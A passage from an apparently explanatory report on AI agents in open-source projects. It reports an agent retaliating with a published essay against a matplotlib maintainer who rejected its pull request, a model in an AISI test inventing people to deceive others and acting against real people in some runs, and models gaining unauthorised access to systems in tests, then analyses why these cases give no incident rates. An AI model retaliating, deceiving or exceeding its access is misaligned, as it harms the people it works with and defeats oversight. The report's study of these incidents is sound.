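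Retaliation is the clearest new problem. Stale bots and dependency bots could not look up a maintainer's history and write an essay about it. The harm also fell on a maintainer this time, rather than a contributor. MJ Rathbun had no more GitHub permissions than any other outsider, but it could pressure Shambaugh by publishing elsewhere.

Luc Esape and the Reddit experiment were precedents for false identities and persuasion, but people had planned them. In AISI's test, nobody told the model to deceive anyone. It invented people because their support might help it finish its task. A community could once address such deception by changing the behaviour of a few researchers, but now it also has to worry about agents that deceive people without their operators intending it.

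The cases also suggest that the ability to converse isn't enough to solve a problem seen on Wikipedia, where newcomers who tried to discuss a revert with a bot got no answer. Both agents could converse fluently, but they used this ability to argue with the person who had turned them down. A reply is worth more to a maintainer if somebody takes responsibility for it and can agree to stop.

If maintainers expect personal attacks, they may explain fewer rejections or let an auto-closer issue them so that no individual's name is attached. Careful newcomers would then lose the explanations they need. No study in this report has tested whether this is happening.

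### Why these cases can't give frequencies

The matplotlib case doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because that would also require a count of the occasions when one could have happened. People heard about the case because it was strange and because Shambaugh wrote about it well in four blog posts. An agent that accepts a rejection and moves on doesn't get that kind of coverage. Other maintainers may also have faced something similar and kept quiet.

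In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. But this rate comes from one difficult exercise with safeguards off, and some runs had faulty instructions. The runs also weren't fully independent, because later agents found and reused things that an earlier one had left online. AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Even with very good records, the rate of incidents depends on which transcripts one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same three and a fourth it already knew about, a rate of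 one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the model had little or no opportunity to gain such access in most of those transcripts. Neither rate measures the risk to a maintainer who rejects an agent's pull request.

Researchers at Anthropic call the matplotlib case "a real-world warning sign" and have run simulations to look for similar behaviour in models from several companies. This is a sensible way to discover what models might do, but the share of simulations that go wrong depends on how hard the researchers made it for the model to behave well.

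Researchers could measure retaliation directly by taking a random sample of agents' rejected pull requests and checking what each account did over the next month, on GitHub and elsewhere. If they followed 300 rejections and found no attack, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. But if the true rate were one in 10,000, they would have to follow about 30,000 rejections for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack.

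A rate that low could still matter. If projects rejected a hypothetical million agent pull requests in a year, it would mean about a hundred attacks on maintainers. Most of those maintainers would be less prepared than Shambaugh, who already knew how such agents worked, had removed much of his personal information from the internet, and had time to write a public reply the same day.
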